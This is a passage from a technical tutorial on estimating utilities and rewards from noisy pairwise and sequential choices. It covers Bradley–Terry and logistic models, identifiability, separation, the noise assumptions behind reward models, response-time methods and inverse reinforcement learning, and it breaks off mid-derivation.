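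Engineers often add *regularisation*, a penalty on large weights. The most common form, the ridge penalty, is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. It makes the estimate unique, but not necessarily correct. In the courier's case, a very small ridge penalty would select weights of about 0.06 per euro and +0.12 per minute, which would imply that the courier likes long deliveries. The estimate also depends on the currency unit. If the engineer recorded pay in cents, the same penalty would select about 0.30 per euro and almost zero per minute, so the courier would appear nearly indifferent to time.

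A missing feature can also distort the weights. Suppose pay and duration vary independently, but customers tip 5 cents a minute and the observer does not record the tips. The weight on minutes becomes −0.075 instead of −0.1, because each extra minute also earns a tip. The observer would conclude that the courier values her time at 15 cents a minute when the true rate is 20. The predictions would remain correct until tipping habits changed.

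*A modern maximum-likelihood theory for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2018) shows that, even if no feature is missing, maximum likelihood seriously overestimates the sizes of the weights when the number of features is not small relative to the number of observations. An observer would then think the agent cares more about the features, or chooses more precisely, than it does.

Shen and colleagues' own experiments suggest that accurate weights and useful results are only loosely connected. They inferred simulated users' weights over 16 to 29 qualities of a text, such as a story or a radiology summary, and used the weights to blend specialised language models into one for each user. With up to 100 comparisons, maximum likelihood weights varied more between samples of comparisons than the averages from a Bayesian method did. Yet the models blended with maximum likelihood weights often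 produced outputs that the users preferred. Producing outputs that a user prefers is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right, though stable weights may still be useful to someone who wants to know what the user cares about.

An observer who controls the offers can avoid much of this by varying the features independently. She can also test the weights on offers that break the usual correlations, such as short deliveries that pay well.

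### When finite estimates exist

With one score per option, the scores are identifiable if the options form a connected graph, meaning that a chain of overlapping menus links every pair of options (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm's condition). A particular set of choices may still not produce finite estimates. If an agent chose A over B in all 10 of its choices, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their scores grows, so the estimated gap is infinite.

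Fang and colleagues cite the exact condition, which Ford proved in 1957. For every way of dividing the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that beat a member of the other group at least once. In the 73-in-100 example, A and C each beat B at least once, and B beat each of them at least once, so the condition holds.

The corresponding problem for features is *separation*. Suppose the courier accepted every offer that paid more than 10 euros and refused every offer that paid less. If the boundary stays at 10 euros, doubling the weight on pay always improves the fit, so no finite weight fits best. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) restates a classical theorem that finite estimates exist only if the choices overlap, meaning that every set of weights puts at least one choice on the wrong side of the boundary.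 The choices of the perfectly consistent traveller from the start don't overlap, because they never contradict her ranking.

Separation can affect only some of the weights. If the courier always refuses night deliveries but decides less predictably during the day, the estimated weight on night is infinite, but her daytime choices still determine the weights on pay and time. *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019) shows that such weights remain estimable, but concludes that meaningful estimation is impossible when the features separate all the choices. This seems right for the sizes of the weights but too strong for their ratios. The courier's choices still rule out many rates of exchange between time and money, because those rates would misplace the boundary between the offers she accepted and those she refused.

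Complete separation is most likely in small samples. In simulations for *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), a paper on analyzing clinical trials, it occurred in 18% of datasets with 49 observations, 3% with 98 and none with 490. Even a large sample can produce an infinite weight if a rare feature always appears with the same outcome. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large data sets* (2023) found infinite estimates in a dataset with about 5.5 million observations and 37 features, using a model similar to logistic regression but with normally distributed noise.

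Candès and Sur calculated how many observations per feature logistic regression needs to produce finite estimates when the features are normally distributed. If an agent accepts half of all offers regardless of their features, finite estimates exist in large datasets as long as there are more than two observations per feature. If it accepts 90% of them, the threshold is about four. Their simulations with 4,000 observations closely matched these calculations. The required number of observations per feature grows without limit as the agent's choices follow the features more consistently.

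The usual remedies, such as a ridge penalty, a Bayesian prior or David Firth's correction, keep the estimates finite by adding information from outside the data. For a single pair of options, Firth's correction is equivalent to adding half a choice to each option. Ten choices of A and none of B then give a utility gap of log(10.5/0.5), or 3.04. Adding one whole choice to each would give 2.40. The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference between the estimates comes entirely from how much the observer added.

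### How many comparisons are enough

An observer with 1,000 options could form 499,500 pairs, but she needs far fewer if she picks them at random. A random graph on n options becomes connected when it includes a proportion of around (log n)/n of the pairs, and fewer comparisons cannot determine all the scores. Fang and colleagues report that with a constant multiple of this proportion, the largest error in the maximum likelihood scores goes to zero as n grows. Earlier proofs required all pairs (1999) and then a proportion of about (log n)³/n (2020). For 1,000 options, (log n)/n is 0.7%, or about 3,500 pairs, though the constant could multiply this several times.

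These rates assume that the observer picks pairs at random, but most real datasets are less evenly connected. Fang and colleagues compare a simulated dataset of 1,000 items and 16,481 comparisons with men's professional tennis, where 1,103 players played 125,137 matches but players from different eras rarely met. A standard measure of connectivity, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the graph, is 0.665 for the simulated data and 0.053 for tennis. The known bounds on the errors in the scores worsen as this eigenvalue falls, so extra matches between contemporaries do little to help compare players from different decades.

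*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) extends connectivity to models that compute scores from features. It defines a ratio for each pair of scoring functions that the observer considers possible. The numerator is how much the two functions differ on the gaps between options that the agent compared, and the denominator is how much they differ on the options for which the observer will use the scores. The connectivity λ is the smallest ratio over all pairs. If λ is close to zero, two functions can agree on nearly all of the data and still differ on the options for which the observer will use them.

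When each option has its own score, λ comes from the same kind of eigenvalue as in the tennis comparison. When utility is a weighted sum of features, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is zero if some combination of features never varies, as under the fixed tariff. Requiring a connected graph in the first case and varied features in the second therefore both amount to requiring that λ be above zero.

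The other quantity that matters is the *margin*, the true gap in utility between two options. An estimate puts two options in the right order whenever its error is smaller than their margin. When the model is correct, Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for any threshold k,

proportion of pairs in the right order ≥ (proportion with margin at least k) − D × C / (k² × λ)

Here D is a constant, and C measures how flexible the class of scoring functions is relative to the number of comparisons, so C shrinks as data accumulate. Wide margins help because less accurate estimates can still preserve the order.

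In simulations with 16 items and a small neural network, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell from 6.9 percentage points with 128 comparisons to 2.8 points with 131,072. If the error had shrunk with the square root of the sample size, as it usually does, it would have fallen 32-fold. The network trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so some of the remaining error may come from incomplete training. In another simulation, accuracy was lower when the losing options were almost all very good or almost all very bad, because both extremes lowered the connectivity.

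Pukdee and colleagues also trained scoring functions on four public datasets of people's preferences between answers from language models. They used 10,000 comparisons from each and tested all four functions on new comparisons from UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
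| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP gave higher accuracy than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which have larger margins but lower connectivity. Those two datasets concentrate on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions. However, PKU-SafeRLHF did no worse than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. Four datasets are too few to establish how margin and connectivity trade off, and "accuracy" here means agreement with another reward model that labeled the test data.

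### Reward models

AI developers use the same likelihood to train systems on human preferences. In an influential early paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which clip was better. A neural network assigned a reward to every moment of a clip, and the logistic rule converted the difference between the two clips' total rewards into a predicted probability of each choice. They trained the network by minimising cross-entropy and trained the robot to earn high predicted reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

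One modification of the logistic rule assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability then stays between 0.05 and 0.95, which allows for occasional mistakes even on obvious comparisons and limits how much one mistaken answer can affect the fit. It also changes the estimated utilities. If people prefer one clip to another in 73 of 100 comparisons, the difference in utility is 0.99 under the plain logistic rule and 1.13 under the modified one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the cross-entropy loss is under-specified until the observer states how preferences depend on reward.

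For a language model, the reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number r. The loss for a single comparison is

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(prompt, preferred answer) − r(prompt, rejected answer))))]

Christiano and colleagues' loss is the negative Bradley–Terry log-likelihood, with a neural network in place of a list of scores. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still uses this loss as the standard framework for learning rewards from preferences.

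Unlike a player in a tennis league, a typical answer in HH-RLHF is compared only once. Fang and colleagues count about 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 answers. If every answer had its own score, the graph of comparisons would consist of isolated pairs, and the winner of each pair would have an infinite fitted lead. One comparison helps estimate the scores of other answers only because a single network scores them all. Public leaderboards such as LM Arena, which rank language models by people's votes, fit the Bradley–Terry model to many comparisons of a few models. One of their datasets has 136,000 comparisons among 53 models, enough to estimate a separate score for each.

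A large network can also separate its training comparisons, giving the preferred option the higher reward in every one, and the loss then keeps falling as the reward gaps grow. Christiano and colleagues adjusted a penalty on the weights to keep the loss on held-back data at 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss. Such choices partly determine the size of the rewards, so two developers who train on the same comparisons with different penalties could agree on which of two answers is better but disagree about how much better it is.

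## Zero point, unit and noise: what choice frequencies leave undetermined

In the simplest setting, an agent makes separate one-shot choices and each time takes the option with the highest sum of utility and random noise. Two developers studying such choices could disagree about how much better one answer is than another, even with unlimited comparisons and no penalty. Each must choose a zero point and a unit for the rewards, because infinitely many sets of utilities give the same choice probabilities. Each must also assume a shape for the noise, and a wrong assumption can reverse which of two options looks better.

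### The free zero point and unit

Suppose an observer adds a constant c to every utility. Each exponential in the softmax rule then becomes

exp(β × [u(A) + c]) = exp(β × c) × exp(β × u(A))

Adding a constant c to every utility multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(β × c), so the factor cancels and P(A) stays the same. Doubling every utility and halving the precision β also leaves every probability unchanged, because the product β × u(A) stays the same.

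The same holds for noise of any shape, because multiplying every total u(a) + ε(a) by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change their order. Song, Qu and colleagues (2026) use this in *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* to show that a model of pairwise comparisons with unknown noise has no unique solution until the analyst fixes a zero point and a unit.

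Because choice frequencies do not determine the zero point of utility, a traveller who would love all three holidays can choose each one as often as a traveller who dreads all three. An observer could add staying at home to the menu and learn which holidays the traveller prefers to it, but she would still not know whether the traveller likes staying at home. The constant can even differ between menus. If a particular menu puts the traveller in a bad mood that lowers the utility of every option on it equally, an observer could not tell this from the traveller's choices.

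Choice frequencies don't fix the unit of utility, so log-odds of 2 could come from a utility gap of 2 at precision 1 or a gap of 20 at precision 0.1. An observer therefore cannot tell from a large fitted gap whether the agent cares a lot about the difference or rarely makes mistakes.

Ratios of utility gaps do not depend on the zero point or the unit. In the earlier example, the traveller chooses Cardiff over Bangkok 55% of the time and Bangkok over Amsterdam 95% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.20 and 2.94. If the softmax rule holds with the same precision for both pairs, the utility gap between Bangkok and Amsterdam is about 15 times the gap between Cardiff and Bangkok.

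Analysts usually fix the zero by giving one option a utility of 0 or by making all the utilities sum to 0. They have several ways to fix the unit:

- set the precision to 1, as the logistic model usually does
- set the standard deviation of the noise in the difference between two options to 1, as the *probit* model does, which assumes normal noise
- set the weight on one feature to 1, so that a weight on price, for example, gives utilities in euros
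- set the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1

The estimated utilities depend on which convention the analyst picks. If an agent chooses A over B 73.1% of the time, a logistic model gives a utility gap of 1 and a probit model gives 0.62, although both fit the frequency exactly.

Estimates of precision also depend on the convention. Helzner measures how closely agents follow expected utility, and fixes the utilities at the endpoints of the scale. The resulting estimates can support comparisons between conditions within one experimental design, but Helzner does not use them to rank language models by overall rationality.

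### Comparing agents

The free unit causes the most trouble when an observer wants to compare two agents, because she can rescale each agent's utilities separately. Suppose Anna and Ben both rank A above B and B above C, with these choice frequencies:

| | Anna | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chooses A over B | 88% | 73% |
| Chooses B over C | 98% | 73% |
| Gap between A and B if both have precision 1 | 2 | 1 |
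| Gap between A and B if both value A at 1 and C at 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Suppose only one of them can have A and the other has to take B. An observer who assumes that they are equally precise would give A to Anna, since she seems to care twice as much about the difference. An observer who assumes that the best and worst options matter equally to both would give A to Ben. Under the second assumption, Anna has a precision of 6 and Ben has 2, so her choices are more consistent because she makes fewer mistakes. Observing more of their choices would not settle the question, since both assumptions fit all their choice frequencies equally well.

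The observer could instead ask how much Anna and Ben would each pay to swap B for A. These amounts of money can be compared, but a euro must matter equally to both people for the amounts to measure how much they care. That is doubtful if one of them is much poorer. The observer could also measure each person's precision on a task where the observer knows the stakes, then assume the same precision applies to other choices. But people may well be more careful with one kind of choice than another.

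Comparing one agent at two times raises the same problem. If Anna is tired and all her log-odds fall by half, she may be making more mistakes or she may care half as much about everything. The choice frequencies fit both explanations equally well, though most analysts would blame mistakes. If only some of her log-odds fell, a change in overall precision could not fully explain it. Either the relative sizes of her utility gaps changed, or the noise changed for only some pairs.

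### A frequency that fits two attitudes to risk

Fixing the unit can also make it harder to measure what an agent wants. Suppose an agent chooses between 4 euros for certain and an even chance of 10 euros or nothing. A common formula gives x euros the utility

u(x) = (1 − exp(−r × x)) / r

where r measures aversion to risk. As r approaches zero, u(x) approaches x and the agent cares only about the average payoff. The agent's expected utility for the lottery is half of u(10). At precision 1, the logistic model gives these frequencies:

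| r | Sure amount as good as the lottery | Chooses the sure 4 euros |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.00 | 27% |
| 0.165 | 3.14 | 62% |
| 0.38 | 1.77 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 62% |
| 5 | 0.14 | 52% |

An agent that takes the sure amount 62% of the time could have an r of about 0.165 or an r of 1. It would swap the lottery for any sure amount above 3.14 euros if r is about 0.165, and for any sure amount above 0.69 euros if r is 1.

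The frequency rises and then falls because r affects the size of the utilities as well as their relative positions. The formula gives the first cent the same value for every r, so a higher r reduces the value of every further cent. The difference in utility between 10 euros and nothing is 10 when r is 0, 4.9 when r is 0.165 and 1 when r is 1. With the precision fixed at 1, a very risk-averse agent's utility gaps are so small that it chooses almost at random, although it would gladly accept far less than 4 euros.

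A second offer with a sure amount of 1 euro would separate the two agents. The agent with an r of 0.165 would take the sure amount 18% of the time, and the agent with an r of 1 would take it 53% of the time. But as r grows, this frequency approaches 50% on every such offer, so extreme risk aversion remains hard to distinguish from carelessness.

Apesteguia and Ballester's *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2018) shows that this is a general weakness of standard random utility models when used to measure attitudes to risk or time. A model is *monotone* if a change in the preference parameter that favours one option always makes the agent more likely to choose it. The standard models can sharply violate this condition, which may leave the parameter unidentified and bias its estimates.

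Delayed payments produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent chooses between 10 euros in one month and 15 euros in two, and a payment keeps a fraction δ of its value for each month of delay. The two options are worth 10δ and 15δ². At precision 1, the agent takes the earlier payment 61% of the time whether δ is about 0.62 or 0.05. An agent that barely cares about next month finds both payments nearly worthless, so the model predicts it will often wait for the later one.

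To remedy this, Apesteguia and Ballester put the randomness into the preference parameter, r. In this *random parameter* model, r varies from one occasion to the next, and the agent always takes the better option for its current r. The sure 4 euros is better than the lottery whenever r is above 0.082, so a rise in the typical r always makes the agent more likely to take the 4 euros.

One frequency isn't enough to find the typical r, because the observer does not know how much r varies. A second offer can provide the missing information. A sure 3 euros beats the lottery when r is above 0.180. If r varies according to a logistic curve, and the agent takes the sure 4 euros 62% of the time and the sure 3 euros 38% of the time, then the typical r is halfway between the two thresholds, at 0.131, and the scale of its variation is 0.1.

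The drawback of this remedy is that the model predicts the agent will never take a sure 3 euros over a sure 4, because every value of r ranks 4 euros above 3. A single mistaken choice of 3 euros would refute the model unless the analyst adds a small chance of error.

The economist Nathaniel Wilcox had proposed a different solution in 2011, which he called *contextual utility*. It keeps the noise outside the utilities but divides each utility gap by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes on the menu. This amounts to giving those outcomes the values 1 and 0 on each menu separately. For the sure 4 euros and the lottery, the rescaled gap is

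[u(4) − u(0)] / [u(10) − u(0)] − 1/2

It rises with r, from −0.1 when r is 0 towards a limit of 0.5. At a precision of 5 on this scale, an agent with r = 0.165 takes the sure amount 62% of the time, and one with r = 1 takes it 92% of the time.

Under contextual utility, an agent whose utility is proportional to money should make mistakes as often when choosing between 4 euros and a lottery for 10 as when choosing between 4,000 euros and a lottery for 10,000. An observer can test this by changing the stakes. The rescaling also means that log-odds from menus with different ranges are no longer additive, so an agent with one stable utility function can fail the loop test that Alós-Ferrer and Mihm proved for the softmax rule.

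### Noise of unknown shape

In both the softmax and probit models, the noise in the difference between two options is symmetric. Suppose instead that x is better than y by 1, and that the noise in this difference is −2 with probability 0.6 and +3 with probability 0.4. The noise still averages zero. The total difference is −1 on 60% of occasions and +4 on the others, so the agent chooses y 60% of the time. An observer who fits the logistic model would conclude that y is better by 0.41.

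If an agent chooses x with a probability p strictly between 0 and 1, that frequency is compatible with any average utility gap m between x and the alternative, positive or negative. Suppose x's utility is higher than the alternative's by a when the agent chooses x, and lower by b when it doesn't. The average gap is then p × a − (1 − p) × b, and there are always positive values of a and b that make this equal to m.

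*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) states the general result, which specialists already knew. Without an assumption about the noise, choice frequencies strictly between 0 and 1 reveal no preference between any two options. This problem does not arise for the perfectly consistent traveller. If she always chooses Cardiff over Bangkok, Cardiff's utility minus Bangkok's is positive on every occasion and so must be positive on average. Noise lets an observer measure distances between utilities, but it also makes their ranking depend on an assumption about the noise.

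Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite Buschena and Zilberman (2000), who analysed one set of choices between lotteries and found that other theories fitted better than expected utility when they assumed the noise had the same spread for every pair, but not when they let the spread differ between pairs.

Skewed noise can also arise naturally. In an example from *Time Will Tell*, an agent chooses between 1 euro for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20 euros. The utility of x euros is x to the power α, and α varies uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one occasion to the next, as in a random parameter model. The agent takes the lottery when α is above 1, which happens 40% of the time. But the lottery's utility can exceed the sure euro's by up to 2.31 and falls short by at most 0.83, so on average it is about 0.05 higher. An observer who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers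 the sure euro.

But this conclusion depends on the unit. The formula gives 1 euro a utility of 1 on every occasion. The observer could instead divide each occasion's utilities by 20 to the power α, so that 20 euros always has a utility of 1. The agent's choices would be the same, but the sure euro would now have the higher average utility, again by about 0.05. Averaging over an agent's changing tastes requires a common unit, just as comparing Anna with Ben does.

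### What response times add

People tend to take longer over a choice when the options are close in value. Psychologists have found this even when they ask people which of two numbers is larger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this pattern instead of assuming a particular shape for the noise. They assume that a larger difference in utility at the moment of choice produces a faster response.

Suppose the agent chooses x with probability p. Let F(x, t) be the proportion of its choices of x that take at most t seconds, and F(y, t) the same proportion for its choices of y. The choices reveal that x is at least as good as y on average if

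F(y, t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] × F(x, t) for every time t

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives a simpler version. By every deadline, the agent must have made at least as many choices of x as of y. Here are two invented agents that each choose x in 60 of 100 trials:

| Choices made within | 1 second | 2 seconds | 4 seconds | Any time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 chooses x | 10 | 33 | 54 | 60 |
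| Agent 1 chooses y | 8 | 24 | 38 | 40 |
| Agent 2 chooses x | 5 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Agent 2 chooses y | 15 | 30 | 38 | 40 |

Agent 1 meets the condition at every deadline shown, although it chooses y slightly faster, with 20% of its choices of y made within a second compared with 17% of its choices of x. Agent 2 mostly chooses y when it chooses quickly. On those occasions y may have been better by enough to outweigh being chosen less often overall, so the observer should draw no conclusion. With real data she would also need a statistical test, since a difference of 10 quick choices to 8 could easily be chance.

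The condition works because larger differences in utility produce faster responses. The choices of x made by a given deadline are therefore exactly those where x was better by at least some amount v, and the choices of y made by then are those where y was better by at least v. If the condition holds at every deadline, then for every positive v, the chance that x is better by at least v is no smaller than the chance that y is. The average utility of x minus that of y equals the difference between these two chances, added up over all positive values of v, so it cannot be negative. The observer does not need to know how many seconds correspond to a particular difference in utility.

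If there is no deadline, the condition requires the agent to choose x at least half the time. Response times can therefore confirm that the option chosen more often is better, but they cannot show that the option chosen less often is better. In the example with differences of −1 and +4, every choice of x would be faster than every choice of y. The observer would see that the 60% majority for y does not show that y is better, but she could not conclude that x is better.

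If the noise is symmetric, as in the logistic and probit models, the condition always confirms the majority choice. Suppose x is better by m on average. By symmetry, y is as likely to win by at least v as x is to win by at least v + 2m, which is no more likely than x winning by at least v. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the condition also recovers the right preference from drift-diffusion models, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. With enough data, an observer who believes in one of these models and applies the condition will reach the same ranking as the model if the model is right, and may avoid an error if it is wrong.

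If the observer assumes symmetric noise, response times can also rank two options that the agent has never compared. Suppose the agent chooses z over x in 80 of 100 trials and z over y in 60 of 100. Under the softmax rule, y must be better than x, because it loses to z less often. But the noise may be larger for one pair than for the other. To allow for this, the observer uses the fact that z lost to x in 20 trials and finds the time of the 20th fastest choice of z over x. By symmetry, z leads x by more than twice its average lead as often as it loses to x, so this time corresponds to twice the average lead. For y, the observer uses the 40th fastest choice of z, because z lost to y in 40 trials. Larger leads produce faster choices, so if the times are 3 seconds for x and 2 seconds for y, z has a smaller average lead over x than over y. This means x is better than y, contrary to the softmax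 prediction.

If the noise has the same symmetric distribution for every pair, response times even predict how often the agent will choose x over y. Suppose another agent chooses z within 2.5 seconds in half of all its trials between z and x, and in 65 of 100 trials between z and y. A response time of 2.5 seconds corresponds to z's average lead over x, so in those 65 trials z's lead over y exceeded its average lead over x. Because the noise distribution is the same for every pair, this is as likely as x beating y, so the agent should choose x over y 65% of the time.

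The 2018 working paper was theoretical. The published version, *Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021), reports that applying these tools "generates remarkable prediction accuracy". Accurate predictions support the assumptions about timing and symmetric noise that produce them. They are weaker evidence for ranking options by average utility when the noise is skewed, because an observer cannot check average utility against anything the agent does.

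The method requires response times to depend on the size of the utility difference in the same way whichever option is chosen. Random delays do no harm if they are independent of the choice and do not systematically reverse this relationship. A habit, such as pressing the left button without thinking, is a bigger problem because an observer would mistake the quick responses for strong preferences.

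The method also assumes that the agent's speed depends on utility differences in one particular unit. In the example of the sure euro and the chance of 20 euros, the fastest choices would be for the lottery if speed followed the original utilities, but for the sure euro if speed followed the rescaled ones. Response times can therefore supply the missing unit only if they depend on the utilities the observer wants to average.

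### Learning the noise from varied offers

An observer who controls the offers has another way to deal with unknown noise. Suppose she can add a bonus to x, or a penalty, and that each unit of it changes the utility of x by exactly 1. In the example with differences of −1 and +4, the agent would choose x as follows:

| Change to x | Chooses x |
| --- | --- |
| Penalty of more than 4 | 0% |
| Anything from a penalty below 4 to a bonus below 1 | 40% |
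| Bonus of more than 1 | 100% |

The jumps in these frequencies give the whole distribution of the difference. Forty percent of the time, x is better by 4, and the rest of the time y is better by 1. On average, x is better by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, which we could not have worked out from the original frequency.

The offers have to vary widely enough, because if the observer tried only bonuses and penalties of up to half a unit, the frequency would stay at 40% and she would learn almost nothing new. Song and colleagues use this approach for pairwise comparisons. They require a continuous feature whose range is wide enough to offset everything else that affects the choice, including the noise. Fixing the weight on this feature at 1 sets the unit, so all the other utilities are measured in units of that feature.

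Prices can play the same role. Bhattacharya (2025), in *Integrability and identification in multinomial choice models*, assumes that the utility of each option is an unknown increasing function of the money a buyer has left, plus noise of unknown shape. Suppose some travellers are almost indifferent between a bus and a train. A small discount on the train moves some of them to the train, and a small discount on the bus moves some the other way. Both flows come from the same group of nearly indifferent travellers, so its size cancels when the observer divides one flow by the other. The ratio shows how much more an extra euro is worth to a traveller who has paid one fare than to one who has paid the other.

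With enough variation in prices and incomes, Bhattacharya can recover both the utility functions and the distribution of the noise from how a population's choice frequencies respond. Because the frequencies are taken across a population, the recovered noise includes differences in taste between people.

### What survives a wrong noise shape

Often an observer can't vary the offers or time the responses. She may still learn the relative weights on features from a model that assumes the wrong noise distribution. Paul Ruud in 1983, and Ker-Chau Li and Naihua Duan in 1989, found conditions under which maximum likelihood gets every weight wrong by the same factor. In the courier's case, the weights on pay and minutes might both come out 30% too large, but their ratio would still be 20 cents a minute.

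The noise must be independent of the features, and the features must satisfy a condition that holds, for example, if they are jointly normal. This is enough because the score from any set of candidate weights can be split into a multiple of the true score and a remainder. If the features are jointly normal, the remainder averages zero among offers with the same true score. Once the true score is known, the remainder doesn't help predict the agent's choice, so including it only adds random variation to the predictions. The log-likelihood is concave in the score, so this variation lowers its average. The best-fitting score therefore has no remainder, and its weights are a multiple of the true ones.

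Many real features break this condition. Delivery times may be mostly short with a few very long ones, and rain is either present or absent. The ratios may then be wrong as well. Even when the condition holds, the intercept can be wrong, so the observer could learn how the courier trades time against money and still misjudge how much she values refusing.

Charles Manski's *maximum score* method needs no such condition on the features. It uses only the sign of the score and selects the weights that correctly predict the most choices. For the courier, a prediction is correct when an accepted offer has a positive score or a refused offer has a negative one. The noise can have any shape, and its spread can depend on the features, as long as its median is zero for every offer. The observer also has to fix the overall size of the weights, because doubling them all doesn't change the sign of any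 score.

Because of this flexibility, the method needs more data. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of choices, so halving the error takes about eight times as many choices, compared with four times for ordinary logistic regression. The assumption about the median also affects which option the method ranks higher. In the example with differences of −1 and +4, the noise has a median of −2, and maximum score would favour y because the agent chooses it more often. That answer suits an observer who wants to predict the agent's usual choice, but not one who wants to know which option has the higher average utility.

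Song and colleagues' simulations compare a method that leaves the noise distribution open with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. They simulated 101 items, compared each pair once and repeated this 1,000 times. Both methods fixed the weight on one feature at 1. The following are the average errors in the score of the strongest of the three items they report:

| Noise in the simulated comparisons | Error with open noise distribution | Error with Bradley–Terry |
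| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal, variance 1 | −0.008 | 0.167 |
| Logistic, variance 1 | −0.016 | 0.206 |
| Skewed mixture, variance 1 | 0.006 | 0.216 |
| Standard logistic, variance 3.3 | −0.070 | 0.012 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the Bradley–Terry model fits worse when its assumption about the noise is wrong. But the noise in the second row has exactly the shape that Bradley–Terry assumes, and the error there is almost as large as with skewed noise. The model fixed the unit twice, by setting both the feature's weight and the precision to 1. If it had estimated the precision, it would have fitted the second row correctly. Most of the error in the first three rows may therefore come from the wrong unit, so the simulations are weak evidence of how much error a wrong noise shape causes.

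The Bradley–Terry estimates of two other feature weights had almost no error under any of the four kinds of noise. Song and colleagues suggest that the large number of comparisons may have protected them. The simulation's design offers a simpler explanation, because neither feature had any net effect on who won. The simulated feature with the fixed weight contained a mixture of these two, and their true weights cancelled the mixture exactly. The features were also jointly normal. A harder test would use skewed features that affect the outcome and let the Bradley–Terry model estimate its own precision.

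## Recovering rewards from sequences of decisions

In the choices discussed so far, the agent chose each option for its own sake. In a sequence of decisions, it also chooses actions for what they lead to, so an observer inferring its goals has to separate the two motives.

Suppose a traveller can buy a plane ticket. Paying for it lowers her utility by 7, and the holiday, one step later, raises it by 10. She values a unit of utility that arrives one step later at 0.9 of a unit now, so buying is worth −7 + 0.9 × 10 = 2, and not buying is worth 0. At precision 1, she buys 88% of the time. An observer who fits a logistic model to her purchases finds a utility gap of 2 in favour of buying. But someone who enjoys paying and does not care about holidays could buy just as often. Their choices would differ only if the airline stopped flying but kept selling tickets. The traveller who wants a holiday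 would then buy about once in 1,100 opportunities, while the one who enjoys paying would still buy 88% of the time.

Computer scientists call inferring rewards from such sequences *inverse reinforcement learning*, and economists study the same problem as *dynamic discrete choice*. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal control decisions reveal the costs that the controller is minimising. In 1987 the economist John Rust modelled when a bus company replaces its engines, which costs money now but saves trouble later. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 2000, assuming an agent that always acts optimally. Many rewards are consistent with such an agent's behaviour, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes every action optimal. They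 chose the reward that most favoured the observed behaviour over its alternatives. Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced a version with noisy choices in 2008.

### The soft Bellman equation

A *state* is a situation in which the agent has to act. Each action a in state s brings an immediate reward r(s,a) and leads to a next state s′ with some *transition* probability. The *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, is the value now of one unit of reward that arrives one step later. The total value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of where it leads:

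Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × [average of V(s′) over the possible next states]

V(s) = (1/β) × log [sum of exp(β × Q(s,x)) over every action x in s]

Together these lines form the *soft Bellman equation*. They describe an agent that maximises its discounted total of reward plus 1/β times the entropy of its choices. In any single state, this is the optimisation problem from the derivation by costly deliberation, with Q in place of utility. The solution is therefore a softmax policy:

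π(a|s) = exp(β × Q(s,a)) / [sum of exp(β × Q(s,x)) over every action x in s] = exp(β × [Q(s,a) − V(s)])

V(s) is the value that the agent achieves by choosing this way. For the earlier utilities of 2, 1 and 0, it was 2.408, or log 11.107. Q and V depend on each other, but because γ is below 1, only one solution exists.

Rust's model leads to the same policy. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that Rust's agent follows the random utility model with fresh Gumbel noise at every step, and that the value of each action takes the place of utility. With a discount factor of zero, the model reduces to McFadden's model of one-shot choice.

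An agent that follows the soft Bellman equation is a *maximum-causal-entropy* agent. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent also applies the softmax rule to the value of each action, but it computes that value as if it would act optimally from the next step on. The two can behave quite differently. Suppose door A leads to a room with one option worth 0.5, door B leads to a room with three options worth 0 each, and the game ends once the agent picks an option. With γ at 0.9 and precision at 1, the Boltzmann-rational agent chooses door A 61% of the time. The maximum-causal-entropy agent values the second room at log 3, or 1.10, because, in Rust's terms, it expects to like one of the three options when it gets there. It therefore chooses door A only 37% of the time.

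### Potential shaping

The log-odds between two actions reveal only the difference in their Q-values, and Q mixes the immediate reward with the value of the future.

To see how much this hides, assign any number Φ(s), called a *potential*, to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Now suppose the new value of every state is V(s) − Φ(s). The new value of action a is then

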